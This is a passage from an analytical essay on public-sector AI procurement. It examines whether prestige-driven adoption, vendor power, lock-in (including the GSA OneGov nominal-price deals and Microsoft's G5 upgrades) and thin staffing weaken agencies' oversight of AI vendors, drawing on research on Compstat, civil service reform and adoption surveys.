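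Xavier likewise rejects both waiting passively for certainty and speeding up under procurement or political pressure. He recommends that public bodies review their AI every three or six months for incidents, near misses, model updates and dependence on suppliers. His framework synthesizes earlier work, and he has not tested it.

### What has to be true for adoption to teach anything

The theories and policies above depend on conditions that buying an AI system does not create by itself. People who think adopting AI for show weakens oversight reply that prestige projects are especially likely to lack these conditions.

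| Condition | Why learning needs it | Why a showpiece may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible pilots | The agency can act on a bad result by stopping | Leaders have already announced a permanent service |
| Recorded results | The next contract team can see what failed and for whom | Nobody defined success, so staff count conversations instead of correct answers |
| Staff who stay | The people who saw the first contract go wrong can write the next one | The vendor or consultants do most of the work |
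| A cost to leaders if promises fail | Leaders have a reason to ask for bad news early | They get the credit at the launch, and a successor may get the blame |

Agencies need results from the public as well as from staff. Pahlka describes an online health-benefits form at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that opened properly only with certain versions of Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader. The department's computers had those versions, so the form worked for officials while many veterans could not open it. Officials who use an AI assistant at work could gain the same false confidence.

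Organisations can also stage the practice they are supposed to be learning. In research on state-mandated teacher evaluations, Duncan reports that school principals, to spare teachers stress, often let them put on a "dog and pony show" on the day of the formal evaluation, following district policy for an hour and then returning to their usual lessons. An agency could similarly run an excellent test before a legislative hearing and none for the rest of the year. Talk can also lose its force. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical paper on corporate social responsibility, describes how managers who keep trying to persuade themselves create tensions that end in a vicious circle of disengagement.

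The supporters' best answer is that an agency can supply the missing conditions after a bad start. A new manager can begin recording errors in the second year, and a council can demand the results. The agency that Tilcsik studied adopted its rules for appearance and still gained the people who put them into practice. Publicity may even make failure more damaging for the leaders of a showpiece than for those of a dull but useful system.

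If, as this answer holds, agencies learn to oversee AI through records, lasting staff and accountable leaders, an agency could get much of the benefit by testing several vendors' models on old cases without deploying any of them to the public. Supporters therefore have to show that live use adds something such tests cannot. They have a reasonable case, because tenants ask questions that no test writer thought of, and agencies learn how a vendor handles problems only once a contract is in force. An agency could learn from both in a small pilot, so the argument supports early adoption much more strongly than large-scale adoption.

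### What this view predicts

If adoption builds oversight, an agency should check its later AI contracts better than its first. The later ones should more often contain an acceptance test and a right to test after award, and staff should more often act on the results. Improvement over time alone would not confirm the view, because outside changes such as M-25-22 raise expectations of all buyers, experienced or not. A researcher could instead compare an experienced agency's contract with one that a first-time buyer of similar size signed in the same year for a similar system.

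Even that comparison could be biased, because agencies whose first project went badly may not buy again, and the experienced group would then contain too many that were competent from the start. Following the same agencies from their first purchase, including those that gave up, would reduce this bias.

Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that checking should improve most when the new system resembles the old one, and less if the original team has left. If agencies improve just as much after losing everyone who worked on the first contract, experience is probably not the cause, unless the team left good records. Agencies that first bought AI for prestige should also catch up, over later purchases, with those that bought it out of need, provided that both kept their staff and recorded their results. Maven began without well-defined requirements, so the Defense Department's later contracts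 for it are one place to look for such improvement.

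## The view that vendor power and thin staffing cause the gap whatever the motive

Suppose the housing department wants an assistant because tenants wait forty minutes on the phone, requires in writing that nineteen in twenty answers be correct, and has a director who wants to know if they are not. People who blame vendor power and thin staffing think the department will still struggle to supervise, audit and challenge its vendor, because the vendor knows more about the product, employs more of the people who understand it, and becomes harder to leave every month. On this view, an agency that bought for need and one that bought for show would end up in much the same position.

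### Quality that a buyer cannot judge

Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. If a mechanic replaces the gearbox and the car runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether the old one needed replacing. The mechanic does know, and can overcharge at little risk.

Much public-sector AI resembles car repair in this respect. If the assistant wrongly tells a tenant that she must pay for a repair, she may well pay without complaining, because she has no reason to doubt the answer. If a system puts an urgent benefit claim at the bottom of the pile, the office may never learn that it was urgent. An agency can therefore use a system for years without finding out how good it is.

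Testing reveals more than use does, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose the department's staff mark 200 of the assistant's answers and find 14 wrong, which makes 93 percent correct instead of the promised 95. The vendor could reasonably blame bad luck, because an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time will do at least this badly in about one in eight samples of 200. To rule out luck by the usual statistical standard, staff would have to find the same error rate in about 460 answers. If the promise covers each of four languages, they would need about 1,840 answers, which take roughly 300 hours to mark at ten minutes each. An agency with 1,200 hours of qualified checking a year would use a quarter of them on one test of one system, and the results might no longer apply if the vendor updated the model the following week.

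The vendor gets much of this information more easily because it can compare results across all its clients and see which updates made answers worse. It has little reason to volunteer what it finds.

Still, the obstacle here is mostly staff time. Cities that shared a set of marked tenant questions could split the 300 hours between them. The argument is stronger for systems that make predictions about people. If a system advises a child-protection office which families to visit, nobody can fully check its advice, because the office never learns what a visit would have changed for the families it didn't visit.

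### Terms that the seller writes

A buyer could make up for some of this ignorance by demanding the vendor's own test results. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain why many buyers lack the bargaining power to do so. The few organisations with the data, specialists and computing power to build advanced AI run it on their own machines and sell access over the internet, using standard-form contracts, at least with smaller clients. A housing department with a modest contract may have to accept the same terms as any other small customer. It also receives no copy of the system to examine, so it can audit only what the contract or the vendor allows.

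The US government is a far larger customer, but Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that it has not secured adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards either. She blames commercial buying routes that were not designed for technology this complex. Tillipman (2026) examined a contract that lets the government use OpenAI's models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI runs the models in its own cloud and controls their safety systems, and she concludes that this control may restrict the government more in practice than the written limits its rival Anthropic had asked for. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), she also lists weak exit rights and too little authority to test among the real gaps in federal AI purchasing.

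Vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since published test results could help competitors and a published description of safety systems could help attackers. But a vendor could show both to an agency's testers under a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy therefore explains an agency's ignorance only when the vendor refuses such an agreement and the agency lacks the bargaining power, or the will, to insist.

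### Suppliers behind the supplier

The company that sells the housing assistant may have built only a small part of it. A small firm might build the assistant on a large developer's language model, run it on a third company's cloud, and translate Somali questions with a fourth company's service. When a tenant gets a wrong answer in Somali, the small firm can see the question and the answer but not why the model or the translator failed. The model's developer may not know that the housing department uses its model.

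Cobbe and colleagues call such an arrangement an algorithmic supply chain. Each company controls the component it provides, depends on what the others do, and may know little about companies even one or two steps away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The chain also keeps changing, so a map drawn when the contract is awarded soon goes out of date. In one of their examples, a company sells universities exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. A university that wanted error rates by skin colour would depend on what Amazon had told the software's maker.

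Even if every company disclosed everything it knew, users might still not hear of some risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes the poor flow of information partly to commercial confidentiality, but also notes that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when components interact, so they appear after the customer starts using the system. The translator and the language model might each pass their own tests and still fail together on a word such as "eviction".

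Contract law has long allowed a customer to hold its direct vendor liable for all the vendor's subcontractors, as with a builder. The department could then sue the vendor, but it would still have nobody who understood the fault, and a small firm may accept more liability than it could pay. How much this matters in practice is uncertain, because the argument is largely conceptual. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence about which organisations actually supply one another as relatively underdeveloped, so nobody can yet say how many public systems depend on a long chain of suppliers.

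### Expertise that governments gave away

The best evidence that vendor power harms public technology predates modern AI. In *Government IT Performance and the Power of the IT Industry* (2004), Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues compared the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan. They rated the industry's power in each country by its contracts with government, the dominance of its largest firms, and how much expertise the government had kept as an "intelligent customer". They judged government IT by its catastrophic failures and cancellations, how competitive its contract prices were, and how modern it was compared with the private sector's.

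Their method, fuzzy-set analysis, grades how far each country fits a category such as "powerful industry" instead of sorting countries into two groups. They found a clear association between governments' weakness relative to large IT corporations and worse long-run performance. Their 2006 book, *Digital Era Governance*, ranked the Netherlands best and the United Kingdom worst. A reviewer in *Journal Reviews of Digital Era Governance* (2007) attributes the British result to a market dominated by very few firms and to management reforms that had seriously undermined the government's own capacity.

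Another reviewer, Michael Cross of *The Guardian*, retells the book's story of how Fujitsu's board flew to London in alarm because its British subsidiary had abandoned a public project. In Japan, doing so would have ruled the company out of future government work. Cross wrote that in Britain a fiasco seemed to have no effect on a company's chances of winning more public work. A vendor in that position has little to fear from an agency that catches its mistakes.

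The seven countries are a small sample and differ in many other ways. A government whose projects keep failing may also turn to large firms for help, so poor performance could strengthen the industry as well as result from its power. Because the index of industry power includes the government's own expertise, the overall association cannot show whether dominant firms or a lack of government experts does more harm. The association also doesn't test this view's claim about motive, because Dunleavy's team measured how projects turned out, and agencies could have bought for good or bad reasons at any level of vendor power.

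Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that an organisation that hands its work to consultants stops learning how to do it, and so needs them more the next time. This is close to Cohen and Levinthal's lockout, and an agency could fall into it even if it outsourced for a sound reason, such as saving money.

### The cost of leaving

Lock-in can keep an agency with a vendor it knows is a bad deal. In an invented example, an agency with 5,000 staff pays its vendor $10 per person per month more than a rival charges for an equally good product, so it overpays by $600,000 a year. Moving staff, data and procedures to the rival would have a one-time cost of $1.5 million.

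| Planning period | Total overpayment | Cost of switching | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | Stay |
| Three years | $1.8 million | $1.5 million | Leave |

Leaving the vendor pays for itself after two and a half years. A director who expects to be in the post for two years, or whose budget office looks no further ahead than that, will rationally stay. If the vendor knows this, it can raise the premium to almost $12.50 before she has a reason to leave.

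The same calculation applies to poor quality. If the vendor's price is fair but staff spend $600,000 worth of time a year correcting its answers, the director has the same choice. She might stay even if an auditor proved every error, so lock-in weakens an agency's ability to challenge a vendor even when its ability to audit is intact. The cost of switching also depends on the contract. A right to export the agency's data in a usable form might halve that cost to $750,000, and leaving would then pay for itself in fifteen months.

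### AI for a dollar or less

The US government has given vendors an unusually good opportunity to build this kind of dependence. In August 2025, GSA began offering federal agencies AI products at nominal prices through OneGov, its programme for negotiating with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. The price is for a whole agency for the length of the offer, so an agency with 5,000 staff pays $1 for ChatGPT, however many people use it and however often. News reports have sometimes got the unit wrong. Robles (2026), in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, is one example. The table combines the terms that GSA (2025) announced for ChatGPT with those for Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the prices on GSA's *Buy SI* page in late November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

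| Product | First offer, per agency | What it included | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 for one year | The business version, 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, training | 50% off metered use until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 for up to one year | Business and government versions, technical help | 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
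| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 for one year | Search, image and video generation, ready-made AI agents | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 for 18 months | Two Grok 4 models, xAI engineers to help agencies install them | $0.42 until March 2027 |

A GSA official told the trade news site FedScoop that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people (*OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). The offers for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were due to end on September 30. Tillipman had warned in March that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". She expected little technical lock-in to a single product but thought months of habit would make any change disruptive. Taking the tools away could also lead staff to use them in secret. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27 percent of government professionals said they already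 used AI that their organisation had not approved.

The vendors renewed on different terms. On September 10, OpenAI announced a 27-month agreement that waives its usual fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of use. If OpenAI restored the fee after 2028, an agency with 5,000 staff would pay $900,000 a year in user fees. Anthropic extended its first offer to the end of October and then also moved to metered pricing (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google kept its price of $0.47 through two short extensions, the second running to February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

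The new ChatGPT and Claude agreements require no minimum purchase, so an agency can stop using either product without penalty. That is better than the steep per-user renewal prices that critics feared. But under metered pricing, vendors charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, and Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner's warning that they do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. An agency may therefore be unable to check its invoice, let alone the model's answers. The discounts are percentages, and GSA's announcements do not mention a ceiling on the prices they apply to.

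These renewals are too recent to show how strong the lock-in is. A better test will be how many agencies switch products or stop using them once the metered bills arrive. Switching should be easier because one GSA list includes several cheap rivals, but a company that sends its engineers into an agency makes its own product harder to remove.

### An earlier free trial

Agencies had accepted a similar offer a few years before. In 2021, after Russian hackers stole data from federal agencies in the SolarWinds attack, the Biden administration asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft offered free upgrades for up to a year from its G3 licence to the more secure G5, whose retail price is nearly 60 percent higher, and sent consultants to install them. Former salespeople told the news organisation ProPublica, for an investigation published in November 2024, that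 they had expected agencies to find the upgrades too much trouble to undo. They said that every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023.

The government's need was real and urgent, so this is the clearest case for the view that vendors can gain power over a buyer with sound motives. Microsoft's salespeople also advised agencies to drop competing security products as redundant, which left any dissatisfied customer with fewer alternatives to return to.

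Microsoft replied that its sole goal was to meet the administration's request, that agencies were free to use other vendors, and that customers stayed because the products worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors. Customers may renew because they are satisfied or because they are trapped, so renewals alone cannot settle the dispute. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who spoke on the record now works for a competitor. But they described the sales plan in detail, and a manager's request to forecast which customers would start paying supports their account.

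In April 2026, ProPublica compared the OneGov prices with Microsoft's offer and warned agencies about freebies. Microsoft's OneGov agreement gives customers who already have G5 licences a free year of its AI assistant, Copilot. GSA defends the nominal prices by saying that agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. It adds that a single negotiator for the whole government has more bargaining power than dozens of agencies buying separately. It also advises agencies to define the problem first, start with a small group of users, set usage limits and review their consumption.

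That advice is sensible, and an agency that followed it would learn a lot from a cheap trial. But the trial would strengthen the agency's bargaining position only if the agency measured the results and kept a workable alternative, both of which take staff.

### Fewer people to do the checking

The federal government has lost some of the people best placed to help. In March 2025, GSA closed 18F, an in-house team of engineers and designers that had helped agencies build software and write better technology contracts. The month before, 21 technologists had resigned from the former US Digital Service, a similar team that the Trump administration had turned into the Department of Government Efficiency. They said about 40 colleagues had already lost their jobs. FedRAMP, the programme that reviews the security of cloud services for agencies, says it operates with "an absolute minimum of support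 staff".

The administration has also recruited engineers through its Tech Force programme, which had brought in 500 by November 2026, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop. That is far more people than left the two teams, so federal technical expertise as a whole may not have shrunk. Headcount is a poor measure of oversight, however. Engineers hired to build AI tools add to the number of systems that need checking, and newcomers need time to learn an agency's rules and contracts. The federal chief information officer has also said that the administration hopes AI can make up for staffing losses. If AI replaces the clerks who know the right answers, the agency loses the people who could have checked the vendor's work.

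Staffing affects what an agency can do even when it has strong formal powers over vendors. On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the military reportedly went on using Claude in operations in Iran, Tillipman writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). The power to exclude a vendor does not provide the testers, access and testing standard an agency would need to examine that vendor's models.

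### Why agencies accept such terms

People who blame prestige can accept all these mechanisms and still ask why agencies sign the contracts. Vendors write one-sided terms, but an agency can hold out for the right to test the system, pay more for better exit terms, or wait. An agency that mainly wants something to announce soon has the least reason to do any of these.

Some official statements about OneGov fit this reply. When GSA announced the ChatGPT offer, its acting administrator, Michael Rigas, called effective use of AI "critical to demonstrating we are the world's AI leader". A week later, he described the Claude agreement as proof that the United States was setting the standard for other governments. But officials often talk like this in press releases, and GSA also promised savings and better services, so these statements don't show why a particular agency placed an order.

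The Microsoft case offers better evidence, because the salespeople told agencies that they were working with the White House. Officials would have had to justify refusing an offer with that backing, but not accepting it. Legitimacy may therefore have helped sell an upgrade that agencies also needed, and buyers under such pressure are less likely to negotiate what happens when the free year ends.

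OneGov makes motives easier to compare because two agencies can order the same product from the same vendor at the same price. Differences in vendor power therefore cannot easily explain why one tests it and the other does not. Differences in staffing still could, but they may reflect motive, because a leader who wants credit for a launch may spend on licences instead of testers.

Vendors' nominal prices may also bring in agencies that have never defined a need. An agency that wants to spend $900,000 on an AI assistant usually has to tell a budget office what it is for, but hardly anyone will ask about a $1 purchase.

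## Whether adoption for prestige can be told apart from adoption for need

The view that adopting AI for prestige weakens oversight depends on a motive that officials rarely admit. A housing director who mainly wants to look modern will still tell the council that an AI assistant will shorten phone waits, and she may believe it. Researchers have to infer the motive. Some compare organisations that adopted a practice early with those that adopted it late. Others survey officials about the pressures they feel, or run experiments on how they choose.

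### Early and late adopters

The best-known attempt to tell the two apart is a 1983 study by the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker, which examined when 167 American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. In the nineteenth century, politicians commonly gave city jobs to their supporters. Civil service rules replaced this with examinations and protected employees from dismissal for political reasons.

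Before about 1915, a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt civil service rules. Larger cities and those with a bigger middle class tended to adopt them first, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that these cities were dealing with real administrative problems. The same characteristics did not predict which cities adopted later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then cities wanted the rules because people expected a properly run city to have them. A researcher could apply the same test to AI. If the first housing departments to buy assistants had the longest phone waits, and later buyers had waits no longer than departments without an assistant, the later purchases would look like imitation.

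This method's weakness is that it infers a search for legitimacy from the failure of other explanations. Late adopters may have had needs that the census did not record. The neediest cities also tend to adopt first, which leaves a more uniform group in which differences are harder to detect. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, studied 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that state and city factors, including city size, the share of foreign-born residents and the length of officials' terms, largely determined when and where reform happened. That fits poorly with the idea that city characteristics stopped mattering, although the two studies cover different periods and cities.

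Late adoption can also have a cause other than administrative need or imitation. Firefighters wanted civil service rules because the rules protected their jobs. *Civil Service Adoption in America* compares more than 1,200 cities and finds that those with a local branch of the firefighters' union were about 25 percentage points more likely to have the rules by 1940, or 14 points when comparing cities in the same state. Some of the influence may have run the other way, since secure jobs make it easier to organise a union. But a researcher with no data on unions could have mistaken their influence for imitation. In AI procurement, a sales campaign could mislead researchers in the same way. OneGov offered the same cheap products to every federal agency within a few weeks, so a cluster of orders in late 2025 would not show that agencies were copying one another.

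### Measuring the pressure itself

*Institutional isomorphism and public sector organizations* (Frumkin and Galaskiewicz, 2004) compares government bodies with businesses and nonprofits, using data from the National Organizations Study, a survey of American workplaces. It found that government bodies were more vulnerable to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure, while the effects on businesses and nonprofits were more sporadic. This makes prestige-driven adoption more plausible in government than elsewhere, but it does not show that any particular agency gave in to pressure or that what it adopted failed to meet a need.

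Carter (2016), in *Institutional Pressures and Isomorphism*, studied one practice, intelligence-led policing, in which a department collects and analyses information about crime and threats to decide what its officers should do. He invited 967 agencies and analysed answers from 254 local ones, with one person answering for each. He scored each agency's adoption of the practice from 4 to 24. Agencies one standard deviation higher on his measure of institutional pressure scored about 1.2 points higher on adoption, after he allowed for size, region and other factors. Those one standard deviation higher in their belief that the practice helps to control crime scored about 2.2 points higher.

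This appears to show that pressure matters but expected usefulness matters more. However, Carter measured imitation by asking how often a department consulted other local departments about intelligence work and how closely it worked with them. A call to a neighbouring department to find out whether its system worked would raise the score as much as a call to find out what was in fashion. The belief in crime control may also have followed adoption, because people who have built an intelligence unit have reason to think it works. Every respondent had attended a federally funded course on the subject, so the sample contains few departments that had not been exposed to professional influence.

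A stronger design would measure need without relying on what officials say. Carter describes earlier research on police gang units, which found that departments with no real gang problem faced outside pressure to fight gangs. Researchers can use crime figures to check whether a department has a gang problem. For an AI purchase, they could use phone wait times or case backlogs from before the contract.

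### How officials choose under pressure

Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure usually occur together, and a 1999 review of 26 articles that tried to test them found only two that measured all three. *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices* (Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2018) separated them by experiment, with eight trials involving 764 Italian public employees. In the first two, participants imagined they were school superintendents choosing between two software packages at the same price. The researchers randomly assigned them to hear no recommendation or one of three. The table shows the percentage who chose the recommended package, or the same package when nobody recommended it.

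| What participants heard about one package | Packages equally good | Recommended package slightly worse |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 43.6 | 11.9 |
| Ministry guidelines suggest it (coercive) | 85.7 | 41.3 |
| The most reputable districts will adopt it (mimetic) | 85.0 | 33.3 |
| The professional association recommends it (normative) | 80.9 | 24.0 |

Each kind of pressure led some participants to pick software that they knew was worse. In the last two trials, participants saw a table of scores and had to work out for themselves which option was worse, and none of the pressures had a statistically significant effect. But with at most about 40 people in each group, those trials could have missed a moderate effect, and the odds of choosing the worse software were still roughly twice as high under pressure. The result suggests that an agency with test scores for rival products would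 be harder to sway, but an agency that has not defined its need will not have such scores.

The experiment is weaker evidence about prestige. Nobody's reputation depended on an answer to an online questionnaire, yet many people followed the recommendation. When Bellé and colleagues asked participants why they would do so, some said they trusted the ministry or their best colleagues. Others assumed the package had some advantage the question hadn't mentioned, or wanted to use what everyone else used. One said that anyone who follows the best agencies "can't be wrong". Some of these people were trying to learn from others and some wanted protection from blame, but an observer who saw only their choices could not tell which.

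### Surveys of AI adoption

Surveys about AI find less imitation than the theory predicts. Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi (2024), in *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?*, surveyed 576 managers in Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. About 52 percent reported at least one AI project in use. Managers reported more adoption when they expected benefits from AI or believed that citizens wanted AI services, or when their organisation had in-house expertise, a clear AI strategy, an innovative culture or supportive leaders. Competition with similar organisations and incentives from national government had no statistically significant link with adoption.

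Madan and Ashok's Canadian survey, in which only citizens' demand stood out, supports the same conclusion. But neither survey cleanly separates need from prestige. Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi counted both a better image and less work for staff as benefits managers might expect, so a manager who wanted AI to make the agency look good would have strengthened the apparent link between adoption and usefulness.

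Citizens' demand is also hard to interpret. Managers' average agreement that citizens wanted AI services was 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint. The link between perceived demand and adoption could mean that managers respond to residents, or that managers who have bought AI prefer to think residents asked for it. Madan and Ashok classify citizens' demand as coercive pressure, while Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi call it normative.

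The European sample was not representative, and about 15 percent of the managers did not know how many AI projects their organisation had in use. A manager who had copied a neighbour would also be unlikely to describe the decision that way, so self-reports probably understate imitation, though by how much is unknown.

Neumann, Guirguis and Steiner, in *Exploring artificial intelligence adoption in public organizations*, studied AI projects in eight Swiss public organisations. They sorted influences on adoption into technological, organisational and environmental factors, and found that environmental factors were generally less critical at every stage. This sorting may hide some outside pressure, because support from top managers counts as an organisational factor even if they support AI because they read about it in *Forbes*, as one of Madan and Ashok's interviewees described. All eight organisations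 also already had an AI initiative, so the study has no comparison group that faced the same pressures and did not start one.

Other studies that Neumann and colleagues review reached different results. In German, Norwegian and Finnish municipalities, pressure and incentives from government were among the main influences on building the capability to use AI, while the perceived value of AI and pressure from the public mattered less. This is almost the reverse of what the seven-country survey found, but the municipal study is several years older and measured the capability to use AI, not whether a project was in use. Research on Chinese local governments found that pressure could encourage them to install chatbots, and that its role changed after installation. Pressure may matter most for the first purchase, in which case a survey that mixes new and experienced adopters would underestimate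 its effect.

More recent work, including that of Nikiforova and colleagues and the 2026 study of German municipalities, mostly describes these pressures without measuring how strong they are or what share of AI purchases agencies make for prestige.

### Copying and learning

The main objection to calling late adopters imitators is that they may have learned that the practice works. The later cities in Tolbert and Zucker's study had decades of other cities' experience to draw on. A city that waits to see civil service rules improve administration elsewhere before adopting them is behaving sensibly, yet its own characteristics might still fail to predict the decision.

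It can be reasonable to learn from others' choices without knowing how those choices turned out. Suppose a housing director thinks there is an even chance that an assistant would help her tenants, and then three neighbouring cities, each deciding separately, buy one. If cities test before buying, they might buy a useful assistant 80 percent of the time and a useless one 20 percent of the time. After three purchases, she should be about 98 percent confident that the assistant is useful. Now suppose that half of all cities decide for show instead, and buy 60 percent of the time whether or not the product is useful. Her confidence should then rise only to about 84 percent. If every city decides for show, the three purchases are no evidence that the assistant is useful, and her confidence should stay at 50 percent.

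An official buying an AI system for a city usually cannot tell whether neighbouring cities bought it for need or for prestige. She may therefore buy in good faith a system that they bought for show, and an observer who saw only the order of purchases would wrongly call her a prestige buyer. To tell whether a buyer was learning from other cities or copying them to gain legitimacy, a researcher would need records of what the buyer knew and how the buyer responded to it.

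| Evidence to collect | If the agency is learning | If it is copying for legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Results at earlier adopters | Good results make a purchase more likely and bad ones less likely | Purchases follow the number of adopters, whatever their results |
| The agencies it follows | Those with similar size and caseload | The best known, even if their work is very different |
| Questions it asked them before buying | Error rates, costs, contract problems | How the launch went and how the public received it |
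| Its response when unpublicised tests elsewhere go badly | It retests, delays or cancels | It carries on until the failure reaches the news |

The researcher would need results from earlier adopters that never reached the news, because a publicized scandal would be as worrying to a director who cares about appearances as to one who cares about tenants. The researcher would also need to follow agencies over several years, including those that considered AI and decided against it. This assumes that earlier adopters measured their results. Those that bought without a defined need will have few to share, which leaves later buyers with little to go on except who else has bought.

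### Whether AI earns approval

An agency that buys AI for prestige expects to impress someone. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, tested how the American public responds to AI in policing. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and surveyed 4,200 people. They varied whether a local sheriff or the Federal Bureau of Investigation ran the system, whether it predicted crime among the public or looked for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency had the resources and expertise it needed.

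Respondents clearly preferred local use. Their reactions to the system's target were more limited and depended on politics. They did not respond to whether the agency was capable of running the system. This suggests that a police chief's public approval does not depend on hiring people who can test a vendor's product, which supports the claim that leaders who seek approval have little reason to build oversight capacity.

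The survey does not show that buying AI wins approval in the first place, because it compares one use of AI with another. Respondents have also not been wrongly arrested or denied a benefit, and they might care about expertise once something goes wrong. Funders, ministers and peers in other agencies are also an audience. They may notice a launch that most residents never hear about, and some of them know enough to ask who will check the system.

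### Signs an outsider can check

Solicitations, contracts and press releases are often public, so a journalist or auditor can check them for signs that an agency had no defined need when it bought a system.

If neither the solicitation nor the contract specifies what the system must do, the agency has probably not tested it against anything. But a missing requirement does not prove that leaders wanted publicity. GAO found vendor-driven purchases that also lacked requirements, and an agency may keep its requirements in an internal document. A written requirement can also be too vague for any product to fail, so an outsider should look for a numerical target that the product could miss.

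Another sign is the lack of a baseline, a record of performance before the system arrived, such as the average phone wait or the share of questions that clerks answered correctly. Without one, nobody can show an improvement. But many offices never measured their own work, so they would lack a baseline even for a useful purchase, and a completely new service has no earlier performance to record. A baseline can also make the system look better than it is. If the housing department measures phone waits in January, when boiler failures bring more calls, waits will probably be shorter by April whatever it buys.

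An outsider can compare the date of the press release with the date of the first test. If the release came first, that suggests the launch mattered more to the agency than the result. But the vendor may have issued the release, or a funder may have required early publicity. An agency that announces a trial and promises to publish the results has also made itself easier to hold to account. Testing first is weak evidence of need if the vendor designed the test and it was easy.

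The last sign is that the agency has published no evaluation a year or more after the launch. It may have kept one confidential, perhaps because publishing the system's weaknesses would help people evade it, or it may have no staff to write one. Even a published evaluation may count conversations instead of correct answers.

These signs show at most that an agency had no defined need to test against. A rushed or understaffed agency has the same signs as one whose leaders wanted attention. The signs also overlap with weak oversight. A missing evaluation is itself a failure to check, so a researcher who used it to identify prestige purchases and then found that those purchases were checked less would be counting the same fact twice.

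Distinguishing prestige from need requires evidence of motive from before the purchase. Budget requests and emails released under public-records laws may record what leaders hoped to gain, and a launch date just before an election or a funding decision may suggest that they sought prestige. Researchers can also spend time inside agencies, as they did when studying Compstat in three police departments, and hear how managers talk about a system when they are not presenting it to the public.

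## Whether agencies that adopt for appearance check less

If the first view is right, an agency that bought AI for appearance should check it less than an equally well-staffed agency that bought similar AI for use. Compstat in police departments and total quality management in American hospitals provide a partial test. These management reforms were not AI or products whose workings a vendor could keep secret, but in both cases researchers compared the reform that organisations had adopted with what they did with it or gained from it.

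### What Compstat is and how quickly it spread

William Bratton introduced Compstat in 1994 as commissioner of the New York Police Department. Analysts mapped each precinct's recent crimes and projected the maps at twice-weekly meetings, where senior officers questioned precinct commanders about their plans. Bratton set out four principles: timely information about crime, tactics suited to the problem, quick deployment, and "relentless" follow-up. At their next appearance, commanders had to show progress on their earlier plans. Without that step, a department would know where crime was rising but not whether its response had helped.

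Other departments copied Compstat quickly. In *The Growth of Compstat in American Policing*, Weisburd, Mastrofski and colleagues (2004) surveyed all 515 American police agencies listed as having at least 100 officers and a random sample of 100 smaller ones, and 530 had answered by January 2000. Among the larger departments, 33 percent said they had a Compstat-like programme and another 26 percent were planning one, while 11 percent of the smaller departments had one. Assuming that every large department would eventually adopt the system, the researchers projected that nine in ten would have it by about 2007, ten years after the first tenth had adopted it. In an earlier comparison of technologies, at most a quarter had spread that far within fifteen years.

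An idea can spread quickly because it is useful as well as because it is fashionable. The survey did not ask departments why they had adopted Compstat, but it asked chiefs to rank their top five goals from a list of nineteen. Weisburd and colleagues gave five points to a first choice, four to a second, and so on. Reducing serious crime averaged 3.32 points among 79 recent adopters and 2.26 among 178 departments with no plans to adopt. Increasing managers' control over field operations averaged 0.91 among the recent adopters and 0.44 among the departments with no plans. The researchers inferred that departments wanted control over their officers mainly to reduce serious crime.

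On that reading most adopters had a real need, but the evidence is thin. Only four of the nineteen goals differed significantly between the two groups, and chance alone would produce about one such difference in nineteen comparisons. The chiefs also answered after adopting the system, and a chief who had just launched a crime-fighting programme would probably rank crime first whatever the original reason for adopting it.

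### Eight months in Lowell

The same researchers then studied three departments closely, in Newark, Minneapolis and Lowell, a Massachusetts city of about 105,000 people. A researcher spent eight months with Lowell's 260 officers, attending meetings, interviewing staff and surveying patrol officers. The team chose Lowell partly because its answers to the national survey indicated that it had fully implemented Compstat (Willis, Mastrofski and colleagues, 2003, *Compstat and Organizational Change in the Lowell Police Department*).

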